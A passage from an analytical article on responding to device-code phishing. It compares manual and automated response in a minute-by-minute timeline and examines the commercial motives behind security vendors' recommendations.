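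The formula leaves out how much false alarms annoy employees. If 5% of alerts were real, 1,000 automatic lockouts would save $250,000 and cost $95,000, but they would also wrongly lock out 950 employees, some of whom would ask the company to switch the system off.

### A device-code case, minute by minute

The illustrative timeline below assumes that an alert appears 5 minutes after the victim enters the code, that software takes 4 minutes to act, and that an analyst takes 2 hours, as in the Donnelly example. It also assumes that the attacker registers a device after 10 minutes, in line with the fastest cases Microsoft described.

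| Time | Attacker | Manual response | Automated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Receives tokens when the victim enters the code | No alert yet | No alert yet |
| 10:05 | Starts reading mail | Alert joins a queue | Software starts checking the alert |
| 10:09 | Looks for unpaid invoices | Alert is still in the queue | Software disables the account and cancels its tokens |
| 10:10 | Tries to register a device | Registration succeeds | Registration fails |
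| 10:40 | Tries to create a rule that hides replies about an invoice | Rule takes effect | Attacker has no access |
| 12:05 | Tries to send false bank details | Analyst disables the account and cancels its tokens | Analyst has confirmed the attack and restored the account |
| 12:30 | Has no access | Analyst removes the attacker's device and mail rule | No device or rule to remove |

The automated response is clearly better here, but by only one minute at the most important point. If the alert had appeared at 10:10, the software would have acted at 10:14, and someone would have had to find and remove the attacker's device whether the response was automated or manual. Microsoft also saw attackers wait several hours before they created mail rules or copied messages. An analyst who took two hours to respond to those attackers would have prevented much of the same harm.

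Even with automation, the attacker read mail for several minutes. If the company had blocked device-code sign-in, the attempt would have failed at 10:00.

### ReliaQuest's interest in the advice

ReliaQuest says in its chapter on incidents that companies must restrict device-code sign-in, but its three action points for this attack are to review sign-in records, investigate the affected accounts and cancel their sessions. ReliaQuest's GreyMatter platform automates this kind of work. The FBI, Microsoft and Okta recommend blocking device-code sign-in first, and many companies can do that with a Microsoft feature they have already paid for.

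The advice about automation also favours the newer product. Feminella and Keyes promote agentic AI and call traditional playbooks, which are fixed sets of automatic steps, "simply too slow" for a four-minute breakout. But they recommend automated playbooks on the same page, and the June report advertises them. A fixed rule that disables an account when a certain alert appears can work in seconds, so a company might get most of the speed from such rules. ReliaQuest publishes no comparison showing how much agentic AI adds.

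Two other vendors, Push Security and Okta, also recommend what they sell, though both may be right. Push Security sells browser protection and calls the browser the most effective place to stop device-code phishing. Okta, which competes with Microsoft in sign-in services, says the design of its own service makes attackers do more work for each target.

Companies can follow much of ReliaQuest's advice without buying anything from ReliaQuest, including introducing call-backs, administrator approval of apps and a list of approved AI tools. There is therefore less reason to suspect a commercial motive behind those recommendations.
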